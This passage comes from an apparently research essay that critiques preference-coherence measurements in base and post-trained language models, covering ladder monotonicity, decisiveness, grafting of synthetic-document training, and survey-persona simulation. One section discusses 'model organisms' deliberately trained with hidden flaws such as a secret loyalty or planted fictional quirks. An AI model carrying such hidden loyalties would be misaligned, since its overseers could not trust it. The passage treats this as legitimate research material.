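The number of components also doesn't correspond to the violations they are meant to explain. GPT-OSS 20B had nearly four components on the Moral Machine. OLMo 3 7B had only one on half-lives, but its violations exceeded the simulated level by about three times as much. Something other than a mixture of rankings must explain the OLMo results. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish several rankings from errors that are correlated across comparisons, which might occur if a model sometimes misjudges one item.

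A single chooser with an odd decision rule can also produce cycles. In the gambles used by Song and colleagues, a chooser might ignore small differences in the chance of winning and pick the bigger prize, but pick the safer gamble when the difference is large. The chooser would then prefer the bigger prize between neighbouring gambles and the better odds between distant ones, which creates a cycle. The psychologist Amos Tversky documented this pattern in people in 1969. Of the 330 cyclic triples that Song and colleagues found across their 20 models, 222 went in this direction and 108 in the other.

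The prompts may also have contributed some components. Chawla and colleagues assigned a role, such as a professional comedian, in half of their wordings and fit the mixture to the pooled answers from all of them, so a component could partly reflect an assigned role. Differences between prompts can't fully explain the excess violations, which remained within each wording and order, but the component counts come from the pooled data.

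An author should also stay the same from one question to the next. If the status-protecting component of a model's moral choices were an author, a document that began with status-protecting answers should continue with them. Chawla and colleagues ran every comparison as a separate prompt, so their data can't show whether this happens.

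## What has been measured on base checkpoints

Few coherence scores come from true base models. Song and colleagues tested some base models on gambles. Of four other relevant studies, only the one by Ajayi and colleagues scores an untouched base checkpoint for coherence, and it tests just one, GLM-4.5 Base. *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) involves training base models, but its main coherence scores are for post-trained ones. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels, 2026) follows Olmo 3 from its base checkpoint onwards, but it measures which values rank highest, not how consistent the ranking is. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) compares fine-tuned models with their "base models", but these are ordinary post-trained models.

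### Better and worse versions of an option

Ajayi and colleagues took outcomes from the list that Mazeika and colleagues used and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, which makes a seven-step ladder with the original in the middle. In one ladder, the middle step is "A human is happy for ten minutes." The bottom step is a faint flicker of contentment, and the top step is happiness more intense than anything the person has felt before.

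The researchers had another model, GPT-5.5, check 146 ladders. For a ladder to pass the first two checks, GPT-5.5 had to choose the higher step in at least 95% of direct comparisons and put all seven steps in the right order from a shuffled list. A third check looked for steps that changed something other than the intended property. The 100 ladders that passed all three checks were used in the experiment.

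Each model then chose between each step and each of 30 fixed outcomes, such as saving one alligator from death. For each ladder and fixed outcome, the win rates of the seven steps form a curve that should never fall from the bottom step to the top. Strict monotonicity is the share of a model's 3,000 curves that never fall.

| | GLM-4.5 Base | GLM-4.5 Hybrid, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Strict monotonicity | 10.1% | 79.5% |
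| Isotonic R² | 0.964 | 0.957 |
| Curves with a significant rise | 87.4% | 79.1% |
| Prediction of held-out choices (AUC) | 0.794 | 0.942 |
| The same with shuffled steps | 0.592 | 0.698 |

GLM-4.5 Hybrid is the post-trained model of the same family. Isotonic R² is the share of a curve's variation explained by the closest curve that never falls (or never rises). The third row comes from a one-sided test for a rising trend. For the last two rows, the researchers predicted each held-out choice from the ladder step and the fixed outcome. AUC is the probability that a random trial the ladder option won gets a higher prediction than a random trial it lost, so 0.5 is chance.

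The base model ranked last of 16 configurations on strict monotonicity, well below the next lowest, which scored 25.3%. But it ranked second on both isotonic R² and the share of significant rises. Using the true step instead of a shuffled one raised its AUC by 0.20, about as much as for Opus 4.6 with reasoning. So the base model's choices depend on what the options describe and mostly move in the expected direction.

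### All-or-nothing answers and smooth curves

The 69-point gap in strict monotonicity may partly reflect a difference in how the win rates were measured, rather than post-training alone. The post-trained models answered each question ten times in each order at temperature 0, where a model always gives its most likely answer. Repeating a prompt therefore mostly produces the same letter, and a win rate is usually 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers scored the base model by log-probability, which can give any win rate between 0 and 1.

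Strict monotonicity treats these two kinds of curve very differently:

| Win rates from the worst step to the best | Result |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Passes |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | Passes |
| 0.30, 0.37, 0.44, 0.43, 0.57, 0.64, 0.71 | Fails |

A model that answered "A" to every question would produce the flat curve and score 100%. The highest measured score was 80.1%, for Opus 4.6 with reasoning.

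Flat curves seem to contribute to the high scores. Only 58% of that model's curves rose significantly, the lowest share of all. Across the 16 configurations, the correlation between strict monotonicity and the share of curves that rose significantly is about −0.54.

The last curve in the table fails because of a drop of one percentage point, which doesn't create a cycle. The fixed outcome beats both the third step (56% of the time) and the fourth (57%), so a model that also prefers the fourth step to the third has a consistent majority ranking, although it fails strong stochastic transitivity. A drop from 1 to 0 is far more serious because the model then prefers the lower step to the fixed outcome and the fixed outcome to the higher step, which creates a cycle if it also agrees with the ladder and prefers the higher step to the lower one.

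How much this matters depends on how the researchers turned the base model's log-probabilities into the 20 trials per step in their trend test. The paper doesn't explain this, but its results rule out some possibilities.

The reported figures show that they did not count the likelier letter in each order as ten identical answers, which would have made the base model's curves as coarse as the others. A curve that contains only the values 0, 0.5 and 1, and that both rises and drops, has an isotonic R² of at most 0.917. At least 77% of the base model's curves (87.4% minus 10.1%) rose significantly and still failed. Even if all the other curves fitted perfectly, the average R² would be at most 0.94, but the reported average is 0.964.

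They could also have drawn 20 simulated answers from the probabilities, in which case chance alone would cause many failures. Suppose a model's true win rate rises evenly from 20% at the bottom step to 80% at the top. With 20 independent answers per step, the observed curve would have no drops only about 19% of the time. Although its true win rates are perfectly orderly, this model would score much closer to the base model than to the hybrid.

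The remaining possibility is that they used the probabilities themselves, perhaps after rounding. That would avoid sampling noise, but any dip that remains after rounding would count as a failure.

The isotonic R² roughly indicates how large the dips were. Seven evenly spaced win rates with two pairs of neighbours swapped, in the order 1, 3, 2, 4, 6, 5, 7, have an R² of 27/28, or 0.964, the same as the base model's average. So the typical dips were probably larger than one percentage point, but they were small compared with the overall rise. If the trend test used 20 trials per step, the rise was substantial, because a curve centred on 50% would have to climb by about 21 percentage points to be significant.

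Ajayi and colleagues give a different explanation in their supplement. They say a high R² with low monotonicity indicates a strong trend in the wrong direction, "as seen for the GLM-4.5 base model". This conflicts with their trend test, which counts only rising curves. 87.4% of the base model's curves passed it, so at most about one in eight could have gone steadily the wrong way.

The base model may still be less orderly than the hybrid, but the 69 points do not measure the difference. Scoring the hybrid by log-probability too would address this. Ajayi and colleagues define two checks that would help separate real reversals from noise: a resampling test and a count of drops too large for sampling error to explain. They do not report results for either.

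### Do mixed personas explain the dips?

In the slides that accompany the paper, Ajayi and colleagues say the GLM-4.5 result strongly supports the view that base models are superpositions of many personas and that post-training selects among them. Dips in these curves are weak evidence for this simulator view, though it may well be right.

Suppose every author in the pool agrees that each step of a ladder is better than the one below. Then each author's win rate against the alligator never falls as the steps improve. The pool's win rate is a weighted average of the authors' rates, so it never falls either, as long as the weights stay the same. Mixing authors can still make the curve less steep.

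A dip must therefore have some other cause. The authors might disagree about which steps are better. Of the 100 ladders, 29 concern US politics and policies, where people often disagree about what counts as an improvement. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, both assistants, determined the order of the steps, and a base model trained on political arguments from all sides wouldn't necessarily rank them the same way.

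The researchers checked whether a model shares the order by having it compare the steps of a ladder directly. The post-trained models agreed with the ladders in about 97% of these comparisons, which is why the researchers call a dip a contradiction within the model, not a disagreement with whoever wrote the ladder. They could not run this check on GLM-4.5 Base, the only base model in the study, because the hardware was unavailable, so they did not establish that it shares the order, as their argument requires.

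The wording could also change which authors are likely. In the happiness ladder, the original outcome is seven words long, while the steps on either side, which Opus 4.6 wrote, each have more than 20. A short, flat sentence may suggest a different kind of document from a careful description of someone's mood. If so, the author mixture is weighted differently at the middle step, and the win rate can fall there even though every author in the mixture prefers more happiness to less.

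An example from the slides fits this, although it involves the post-trained model. When GLM-4.5 Hybrid compared the happiness ladder with saving the alligator, the win rate fell in two places, one of them between the third step and the short original sentence. This is only one curve, but the researchers could test the idea on all 100 ladders by counting how many dips occur at the original wording, or by rewriting the middle steps in the same style as the rest.

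### Decisiveness as a gauge of damage

Researchers have also used decisiveness to detect whether fine-tuning has harmed a model. Arcadia Alignment studied "model organisms", models deliberately given a flaw or quirk, such as a secret loyalty, so that researchers can study it. Across ordinary models, decisiveness tended to rise with capability. Almost every model organism was less decisive than the model it came from, often by a wide margin. Many also became worse at following instructions, even when their MMLU scores barely changed.

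The starting models, such as Qwen3-14B, were already post-trained, so the drop says nothing directly about how decisive a model is before post-training.

Readers of the post disputed how much damage there was. An AuditBench author, whose team made some of the model organisms in the study, said the team had trained its Qwen models in a new chat format without reasoning, which probably explained why their reasoning looked broken. Another commenter accepted that decisiveness might point to something real but thought the other evidence was weak because, for example, a model trained to be poetic or humorous isn't supposed to follow precise instructions as well as before.

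The change of chat format could have lowered decisiveness too, but Nutter and colleagues found a similar drop without it. They trained models on synthetic documents with no chat format, such as invented news articles and company letters, that described a fictional AI called PRISM-4 and its quirks. Qwen3-14B's decisiveness still fell by about half, while its average score on tests of knowledge, instruction-following and tool use fell only from 80.7 to 75.1. Decisiveness is evidently more sensitive to this training than those test scores are, but it's less clear what causes it to change.

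Training on documents may have reduced decisiveness by making the assistant answer more like a base model again. Arcadia Alignment collected 18,584 responses from Qwen models trained on such documents, and 15.2% of them mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker. In a sample of 300 of these responses, 41% replied to prompts unrelated to AI or technology. A model that brings up its training documents in reply to unrelated prompts may also be less likely to treat a forced choice as a question to the assistant.

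A drop in decisiveness also need not mean that the ranking has become less orderly. In one of the experiments by Nutter and colleagues, a version of Qwen3-14B lost 40% of its decisiveness while its cycle rate hardly moved, from 11.6% to 11.4%. (They drew the triples from items next to one another in the fitted ranking, so these rates are not comparable with those from other studies.)

### Did post-training create the decisiveness?

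Nutter and colleagues propose that the damage occurs because training on synthetic documents interferes with the post-training that gave the model its coherence. To avoid this, they train a copy of the base model on the documents and add the resulting change in weights to the post-trained model, a method they call grafting. Grafting uses the same documents and training objective as training the post-trained model directly, so any difference in results comes from which checkpoint learned the documents.

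| Decisiveness | No added documents | Documents after post-training | Grafted from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.653 | 0.334 | 0.445 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.848 | 0.416 | 0.733 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.677 | 0.568 | 0.634 |
| Olmo 3 32B Instruct | 0.613 | 0.319–0.442 | 0.634 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 0.332 | 0.180–0.216 | 0.353 |

(The ranges for Olmo cover updates learned after instruction tuning, after DPO and at the end of post-training.)

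Grafting might do less damage than ordinary training only because its overall effect is weaker. This is a serious concern for Olmo 3 32B Instruct, which gave a 93% probability to the fictional company and its AI being real after ordinary training, but only 48% after grafting. An experiment with Qwen3-14B addresses this concern better by roughly matching the strength of belief. The researchers taught the model false claims, such as that Ed Sheeran won an Olympic gold medal in the 100 metres, and stopped ordinary training early, once it believed them about as strongly as the grafted model did. Decisiveness was 0.331 for the ordinarily trained model and 0.601 for the grafted one, which suggests that the choice of checkpoint to train on the documents matters even when belief is about equally strong.

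This supports the claim that the documents interfere with something that post-training added or changed. It doesn't show that the base model lacked coherence before post-training, because every number in the table is for a post-trained model and the main results include no decisiveness score for an untouched base checkpoint. Post-training may have created the coherence, or it may only have made it visible in answers to forced-choice questions.

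The closest substitute for a measurement on a base checkpoint is an experiment in which Nutter and colleagues did the post-training themselves. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on a further 27 million tokens of educational web text and then on 200,000 instruction examples. The resulting assistant's decisiveness was 0.176, compared with 0.653 for the released Qwen3-14B. The two models share a base model, so most of the released model's decisiveness evidently comes from its much longer post-training.

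Even 0.176 may overstate how much the lightly trained model preferred anything. The researchers compared 500 items in 12,500 pairings, so each item appeared about 50 times, and they randomised which option came first. Suppose that each pairing used only one order, as their description suggests, and that a model always answered "A". The random order would then decide every comparison, and some items would win more often than others by luck. The fitted utilities would spread out enough to give a decisiveness of roughly 0.16. (This ignores the effect of choosing the pairs adaptively.)

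A fitted decisiveness below about 0.2 is therefore compatible with either no preferences or moderate preferences combined with a strong position bias. A base model could easily score in this range, and we could not tell from the score alone which description is correct.

Much larger models also give strong but inconsistent answers. A 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model's individual answers had an average strength of 0.98, close to the maximum, but its order consistency was only about 70%. The decisiveness fitted to those answers was only 0.62, a drop of the kind that position bias causes.

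The two Olmo models in the table are further evidence that post-training matters. They share a midtrained base checkpoint, yet the Instruct version has a decisiveness of 0.613 and the Think version only 0.332. If decisiveness came mainly from pretraining, the two scores should be closer. However, the Think model normally reasons before it answers, and log-probability scoring measures its answer without that reasoning. Nutter and colleagues suspect that this model's chat format distorted its answers to separate questions about whether people and companies are real, and the format could have distorted its answers here too.

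For those questions, the researchers compared the probabilities of two completions, such as "real" and "fictional", under seven wordings. The two completions together typically had less than 5% of the total probability for four of the wordings with Qwen3-14B and five with Llama 3.3 70B. Sampling full answers and having another model classify them gave similar results overall (a correlation of 0.97), so the low totals did not invalidate the comparison. But both models are post-trained, and a base model would need the same check, on the preference questions themselves, before its decisiveness could be good evidence of preferences.

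### Values before and after post-training

Sun, Conmy and Engels used responses to user queries instead of forced-choice answers. They gave each checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B the same 43,960 queries, each of which set two values against each other. The 265 values included playfulness and sensitivity to mental health. Another language model rated, from 0 to 6, how strongly each response favoured each of the two values. The value with the higher rating won, and a Bradley-Terry model turned the wins into a ranking.

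The ranking changed most during instruction tuning and DPO, and very little during reinforcement learning. The base model ranked values like luxury, goal orientation and sexual freedom relatively high, and values like age-appropriateness and care around trauma relatively low. Instruction tuning moved the second group up, and DPO moved it back down. Post-training therefore changed the base model's order rather than simply strengthening it.

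The base model's place in this sequence needs careful interpretation because, for many of the safety-related values, the highest-rated responses are refusals. For example, a response can show respect for intellectual property by declining to help copy something. A base model has had little training in refusing and tends to continue whatever the query started, so it will rank such values low regardless of what the people who wrote its training data thought about them. Sun, Conmy and Engels give much the same explanation for the base model's apparent lack of concern for safety.

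Refusal also accounts for much of the variation between finished assistants. The researchers compared the value rankings of 12 leading models with how often each value calls for a refusal. The correlations were strongly positive for the Claude models and strongly negative for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The researchers then built a second test from queries and model responses chosen to avoid refusals. The safety-related values still tended to move together, so refusal was not the only thing linking them.

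Sun, Conmy and Engels describe base models as "fundamentally incoherent" in their introduction but do not test this. Their data could show whether the claim is true, although the base model's ranking alone does not, because a Bradley-Terry fit yields a ranking from almost any data. They have published the test and their models, and Olmo's checkpoints are public, so other researchers could hold out a fifth of the queries and measure how well each checkpoint's ranking predicts the winners. Repeating this on the version without refusals would show how much of the base model's consistency, if it has any, comes from its tendency to comply with the request.

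## What a high score may track other than preferences

If a base model has high held-out accuracy and few cycles even after researchers correct for position bias, its answers follow a single ranking of the outcomes. But the model would score just as well if it ranked outcomes by how many people want them or by how pleasant their descriptions sound.

### What most people would choose

Nearly everyone prefers health to illness, so a model that predicts the typical answer will pick health. On a list of outcomes that people agree about, it will look coherent whether or not it has any preferences. If a share q of authors follow one ranking and the rest follow its exact reverse, as in the 80/20 pool, decisiveness over separate prompts is 2q − 1 and the cycle rate is q(1 − q). With 95% agreement, decisiveness is 0.9 and the cycle rate is just under 5%.

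If 60% of people prefer a kayak to a parrot, a model that reproduces the shares picks the kayak 60% of the time, while a model that reports the majority picks it every time. Mazeika and colleagues report a cycle rate below 1% for their largest models. For a model that reproduces the shares, a rate that low would take about 99% agreement among people on every pair, and people surely disagree more than that about kayaks, parrots and carbon taxes. A model could reach it more easily by always giving the majority's answer.

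Pretraining trains a model to match how often each answer appears in its training text. If a base model's choices reflect only what people want, it should strongly favor one option where people agree and give both options similar probabilities where people are split. Researchers could test this by comparing the model's choice probabilities with survey results for the same pairs of options.

Some critics of Mazeika and colleagues think assistants do something similar and answer by guessing what the median person in the training data would prefer. The main evidence on this is utility convergence. Mazeika and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between two models' fitted utilities rose with the models' MMLU scores. They attribute this convergence to overlapping pretraining data but argue that it matters more than an ordinary training-data bias, because utilities have more structure and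 can guide choices. The critics could accept the same cause, but they disagree about whether the data gave the models values or only knowledge of other people's values.

Some of the convergence may come from better measurement. Let the reliability of a model's utilities be the correlation between two independent measurements of them. Then

measured correlation = true correlation × √(r₁r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two models' reliabilities. If two models' underlying rankings correlate at 0.9 but each reliability is only 0.3, the measured correlation is 0.27. With reliabilities of 0.95, it is 0.86. (For utilities centred on zero, cosine similarity and correlation are the same.) Small models could therefore look different from one another just because their answers are noisy.

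Noise doesn't explain everything. When Wang and colleagues had models choose between occupational tasks, weaker models tended to agree more with other weak models than with strong ones. If the models differed only in noise, the formula would predict the opposite, because a weak pair has two noisy measurements instead of one. Agreement also depends on the subject. The median rank correlation between models was 0.79 for types of question but about 0.5 to 0.6 for sectors of work. On the Moral Machine dilemmas, Chawla and colleagues found a correlation of 0.06 between Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 31B, two models from the same developer.

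All these models were post-trained, so similar post-training could also have made them alike. Fitting utilities to the base versions of several model families would show how much of the similarity existed before post-training. It would not show whether the base models share values or share knowledge about people.

### Asking about the typical person

A more direct control is to ask about the same pairs again, replacing "Which would you prefer?" with "Which would most people prefer?", and fit a second ranking. If the two rankings match as closely as two measurements of the same ranking would, the answers give no evidence of a preference beyond knowledge of what people want. Measurement noise lowers the correlation between the rankings, so the comparison should use the reliability formula to correct for it. If each ranking has a reliability of 0.9, a measured correlation of 0.85 becomes 0.94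 after correction.

The comparison should use the rankings and not decisiveness. If 60% of people prefer the kayak, an ideal predictor gives it 60% on the original question, but close to 100% on the question about what most people prefer if the imagined respondent knows the majority view. The second question would then produce much higher decisiveness even though the predictor's knowledge is the same.

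With a base model, the two questions may mean nearly the same thing, since "you" refers to whoever is answering. The simulator view predicts a close match between the answers. A mismatch would be more interesting, but it wouldn't establish that the network has its own preferences, because the people who fill in questionnaires may not be typical.

The closest thing to this control in the work of Mazeika and colleagues is a simulated citizen assembly. They had Llama 3.3 70B Instruct vote on each question as six different people, with profiles drawn from US census data. Before any further training, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct agreed with the majority on 73.2% of the test questions, so an assistant's own choices were already fairly close to those of a simulated public. With only six voters, the majority is noisy, which probably lowers the figure, but both models are Llama assistants, and their similar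 training may raise it.

Some preferences look like poor guesses about what the median person prefers. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's fitted utilities that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, which few people would endorse. However, when one critic reran comparisons of this kind with both options stating what happens to each group, the differences between nationalities and religions shrank considerably. One could answer that the new wording describes different states of the world, so the utilities needn't match. Even so, the preferences hardest to explain as typical human opinion seem to be sensitive to how the options are worded.

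Other preferences have a more obvious human source than Wang and colleagues allow. They offered models a shorter or longer version of the same task. At the same output length, models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as writing metaphors. Wang and colleagues count this among the preferences that training objectives don't easily explain. But people also avoid tedious work and write about it a lot, so a model could have learned this preference from pretraining. They acknowledge that they tested neither base models nor people, so their data can't show whether it did.

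### General capability

In Mazeika and colleagues' results, coherence improves as MMLU scores rise. Greater capability could improve coherence scores without changing what a model prefers. A more capable model understands more of the descriptions and is better at connecting its answer to the right letter, so any ranking it has will be easier to detect. MMLU also uses lettered options, so a model that can't match letters to their contents will do badly on both tests, however much it knows.

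The models also differ in several ways, including size, training data and post-training, and we can't tell from a correlation across all of them which difference matters. Comparisons within one family are more informative because the models differ in fewer ways. Half of the 28 open-weight models that Mazeika and colleagues list are Qwen models, with seven sizes from each of two generations, so they could report the trend separately for each generation.

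Wang and colleagues found a similar trend in 20 newer models from ten providers, using a broader capability index and tasks that the models had to carry out. On choices between questions, the correlation between capability and the logged cycle rate was −0.67. Leaving out the six models with the strongest position bias weakened this correlation to −0.60. It also weakened the rank correlation to −0.43, which was no longer statistically significant. On occupational tasks, similar filtering left a correlation of only −0.25.

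The researchers prefer the unfiltered figures because a cycle is incoherent whatever its cause. That is reasonable for describing behaviour, but the filtered figures are more relevant to whether capable models have firmer preferences, and they are much less impressive.

Capability scores don't determine decisiveness, either. Nutter and colleagues used synthetic documents to make two versions of Llama 3.3 70B, one by direct training and one by grafting. The two versions had almost identical average scores on tests of knowledge, instruction-following and tool use (72.7 and 72.8), yet the grafted one was far more decisive. Something other than capability evidently has a large effect, though a comparison of two damaged assistants doesn't show that capability is irrelevant.

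Researchers could isolate capability in base models by following one model through its pretraining checkpoints, where the design and the developers stay the same. They should measure capability with questions that don't use lettered options. If preference coherence rises only when the model learns to handle lettered questions, not as its knowledge grows, the increase probably reflects the test format.

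### Pleasant or familiar wording

A model could also rank the descriptions themselves. If each description has a score for how pleasant it sounds, and the model always picks the one with the higher score, its choices will be perfectly transitive. The same is true if the score measures familiarity, such as the probability the model assigns to the text.

Wording affects which tasks assistants choose. Wang and colleagues found that models favoured well-written questions and strongly avoided obscene ones. Obscenity lowered a question's rating by 463 Elo points, so an obscene question would lose to an otherwise similar one about 93% of the time. In a later study of how much models value different groups' lives, critics noticed a large gap between "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens", although the two phrases describe the same people.

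Familiarity might also explain part of the preference that Wang and colleagues found for questions whose ideal answers resemble what models write without direction. These 20 questions were synthetic, while the other 180 in the set came from people on Quora. The models may prefer the 20 for their topics or because the text resembles their own. Having a language model rewrite all 200 questions in one style would help separate these explanations.

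Descriptions of better outcomes usually contain more pleasant words, so even if wording predicts the ranking, the model may be responding to the outcomes themselves. The ladder test of GLM-4.5 Base can't separate the two. Its better steps tend to sound better, so the model could have followed the tone of the descriptions instead of comparing what they describe.

Gilg and colleagues tried to separate a model's evaluation of a task from the task's content. They trained one probe to predict utilities from Gemma-3-27B's activations and another to predict the same utilities from the output of a text encoder, a separate model that turns text into a list of numbers. For the default Assistant, Gemma's probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points below harmless ones, and the encoder's probe scored them 3.23 points below, so much of the ranking could be recovered from the text. But under the evil persona,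 Gemma's probe favoured the harmful tasks, while the encoder's still scored them 1.01 points lower. A fixed preference for pleasant text can't explain that reversal, but it could still explain a base model's ranking, which would have to be tested separately.

Research on factual comparisons offers a good design for such a test. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten models questions such as which of two rivers is longer. They were testing whether the models used their knowledge or relied on cues, such as how famous each river is. Fame often points to the right answer, so they built a balanced set of questions in which each cue was right half the time and every combination of cues was equally common. They then divided each model's accuracy when a cue was right by its accuracy when the cue was wrong.

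The ratio was about 1.1 to 1.25 for fame, measured by web page views, and about 1.05 to 1.15 for a cue based on how closely a name is associated with words like "longest". The order of the two names usually mattered more than either cue.

The same design would work for preferences. "A horrific disease finally dies out" describes a good outcome in grim words, and "A beloved children's hospital closes" does the reverse. Researchers could balance four features: which outcome people judge better, which description sounds more pleasant, which text the model finds more probable, and which option comes first. If a base model's choices mostly follow pleasant wording or text probability, a coherent ranking is little evidence of preferences about outcomes.

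Half of the prompts that Lehmann and colleagues used ask for the smaller item, which suggests another control. Asking a model which outcome it would rather avoid, instead of which it prefers, should reverse its ranking. A model that picks the more familiar text would choose the same option for both questions. This check won't detect a bias towards pleasant wording, because a model could match pleasant words with "prefer" and unpleasant ones with "avoid".

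### Consistent answers to factual questions

Every preference-coherence score can also be computed from answers to factual questions, such as "Which city has the greater population?" In Chawla and colleagues' data, Gemma 4 31B's choices fitted a single ranking for city populations as well as for moral dilemmas. The city ranking shows what the model believes, or at least what it tends to answer, rather than what it prefers.

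A consistent ranking may not reflect knowledge. Three models had a single ranking of isotopes by half-life, and Chawla and colleagues suggest that models without much knowledge of the subject may settle on one uninformative ranking. Similarly, Lehmann and colleagues found that a simple statistical model using only fame, word associations and order predicted the choices of the smallest models they tested better than the figures those models gave for each item.

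Consistency also varies by subject within one model. According to *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025), GPT-4o had an inconsistency score of 0% when comparing the positions of US cities but 13.7% on ancient dates. For o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model from OpenAI, the scores were under 5% and 36.8%. Among open models, size had no clear relationship to consistency on dates. A preference score could similarly depend on how familiar the model is with the outcomes.

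This makes factual questions a useful control for base models. Researchers can put facts and outcomes in the same format, with the same number of comparisons, and compare the scores:

| Facts | Outcomes | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model can follow a ranking, which could be of any kind |
| High | Low | The model can do the task, but its preferences are weak or its likely authors disagree |
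| Low | Low | The model may not be answering the questions |
| Low | High | The outcomes have something the facts lack, such as broad agreement, telling wording or real preferences |

The author-mixture formula predicts the second row for outcomes that people disagree about, because authors with opposite values still mostly agree about which city is larger. The difficulty of the facts should roughly match the unfamiliarity of the outcomes, since a list of very large and very small cities would be too easy.

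The comparison might also show that a model treats both kinds of question alike. The probe that Gilg and colleagues trained on task preferences also separated true statements from false ones, by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma-3-27B and 1.3 in Qwen-3.5-122B. They cite earlier work that found a single direction in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that controls judgements of value, sentiment and truth. When these models choose, they may represent something closer to "the right answer" than to "what I want". This explanation would be especially plausible for a base model if it treats a forced-choice question as part of a quiz.

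### Could knowledge of human preferences become values?

A defender of Mazeika and colleagues might accept that a model's ranking began as knowledge of what people want, but argue that this knowledge could still come to function as the model's own values. People also learn many of their values from other people.

The citizen assembly experiment shows why this is hard to rule out. Mazeika and colleagues went on to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to match the simulated votes. For each pair, the main part of the loss was

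−p log P("A") − (1 − p) log P("B"),

where p is the share of citizens who chose option A. This is the average pretraining loss on a document that records one randomly chosen citizen's vote. The model was in effect learning to predict a crowd, and its agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The researchers describe the result as rewriting the model's utilities.

When asked open-ended questions, the retrained model named its highest-utility option 30.0% of the time, compared with 36.6% before retraining. So a ranking that the model learned as a prediction carried over to new questions almost as well as the original one. Either predictions can become values quite easily, or answers to hypothetical questions don't distinguish the two. The second explanation seems more likely, because a model that has learned how people vote can also predict how those people would answer an open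 question.

A buyer for a souvenir shop might rank a thousand souvenirs by how well they will sell. The ranking could be consistent and accurate, and guide what the buyer orders, but the buyer may not want any of the souvenirs. To show that the ranking had become the buyer's own taste, we would need to see it affect choices that have nothing to do with pleasing customers. Similarly, to show that a language model's ranking reflects its own preferences, we would need to see it affect what the model does when nothing in the text calls for anyone's preferences.

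The gap between utilities and behaviour in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* suggests that assistants are far from meeting this standard. Across seven post-trained models, fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices. The models then wrote entries for an imaginary competition whose sponsor would fund a stated outcome if their entry won. Judges preferred the entry written for a high-ranked outcome only 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Entries written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons.

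Outcomes had some effect. When the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, the entry beat one written with no stated outcome only 40.5% of the time. But the researchers chose these causes because post-training had probably taught models to avoid them, so the result doesn't show that the models' own rankings caused the effect.

The same experiment would be difficult to interpret with a base model. If the text describes a writer who cares about the prize, a good predictor should continue with a better essay, and the improvement would reflect the writer's motivation. A cleaner test needs an event that nobody's wishes can influence, like the coin flip that Marks and colleagues used with the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers could write texts in which a coin flip determines which of two outcomes happens, taking the outcomes from the top and bottom of the base model's own fitted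 ranking instead of using tasks chosen from the assistant's preferences. If the model consistently favoured the higher-ranked outcome, that would be evidence that the ranking reflects more than predictions about people, provided that the effect also appeared in dry records of coin flips, where an author has no reason to arrange a happy ending.

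## Scoring a specified persona, and tests beyond the choices

Scoring one persona at a time is a more modest plan than a coin-flip test, which is meant to detect preferences in the network itself. The researcher writes a text that makes clear who is speaking, puts every forced-choice question after it, and fits utilities to the answers. The score then describes the person in the text, as the model portrays them.

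Scores from several hundred personas would also measure how well the model keeps to an imagined person's ranking over many questions. Researchers could compare this skill at imitation between a base model and its post-trained version without assuming that either one has preferences of its own.

The target is the score that real people get on the same questions, rather than a perfect score. People contradict themselves, so if real respondents' choices form cycles 5% of the time (an invented figure), a model whose personas never form cycles is a worse imitation than one whose personas form them 5% of the time.

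### Backstories and real respondents

Kang's dissertation, *User Simulation via Language Models* (2026), collects several studies that use base models as stand-ins for survey respondents. Each persona comes from a backstory, a first-person life story that a language model, usually a base model, writes in answer to "Tell me about yourself." In one backstory, a narrator now in their sixties describes growing up poor in the backwoods. Kang puts the backstory at the start of the prompt, then asks the survey questions in sequence, keeping the earlier answers in the prompt.

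To imitate a particular survey, Kang first asks every persona about traits such as age and education. Kang then pairs each real respondent with the persona most likely to share their traits and adds the respondent's traits to that persona's story.

The table covers a 2016 Pew Research Center survey on food and biomedical issues. Distance (the Wasserstein distance) measures how far the model's answers would have to move along the answer scale to match the public's, so 0 is a perfect match. Cronbach's alpha rises as answers to different questions correlate more strongly across respondents.

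| | Distance, list of traits | Distance, backstory | Alpha, backstory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.238 | 0.227 | 0.708 |
| Llama 3 70B, post-trained | 0.422 | 0.413 | 0.754 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, base | 0.347 | 0.247 | 0.715 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, post-trained | 0.567 | 0.472 | 0.640 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 0.432 | 0.416 | 0.717 |
| Real respondents | – | 0.057 | 0.784 |

(The human distance compares random halves of the respondents with each other. It involves no backstories.)

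The two larger base models came much closer to the public than their post-trained versions did. The closer of the two was still about four times as far from the public as one half of the public was from the other.

Ranking the models by alpha would have produced a different winner. The post-trained Llama 3 70B has a higher alpha than its base version, and closer to the human figure, although its answers are nearly twice as far from the public's. Given only a list of traits, Llama 3 8B reached an alpha of 0.779, almost the same as real people's, at a distance of 0.432. Kang attributes this model's high alpha to copying its earlier answers. Alpha isn't a preference-coherence score, but such a score could easily have the same problem, because a persona can be consistent and still poorly resemble the people it is supposed to represent.

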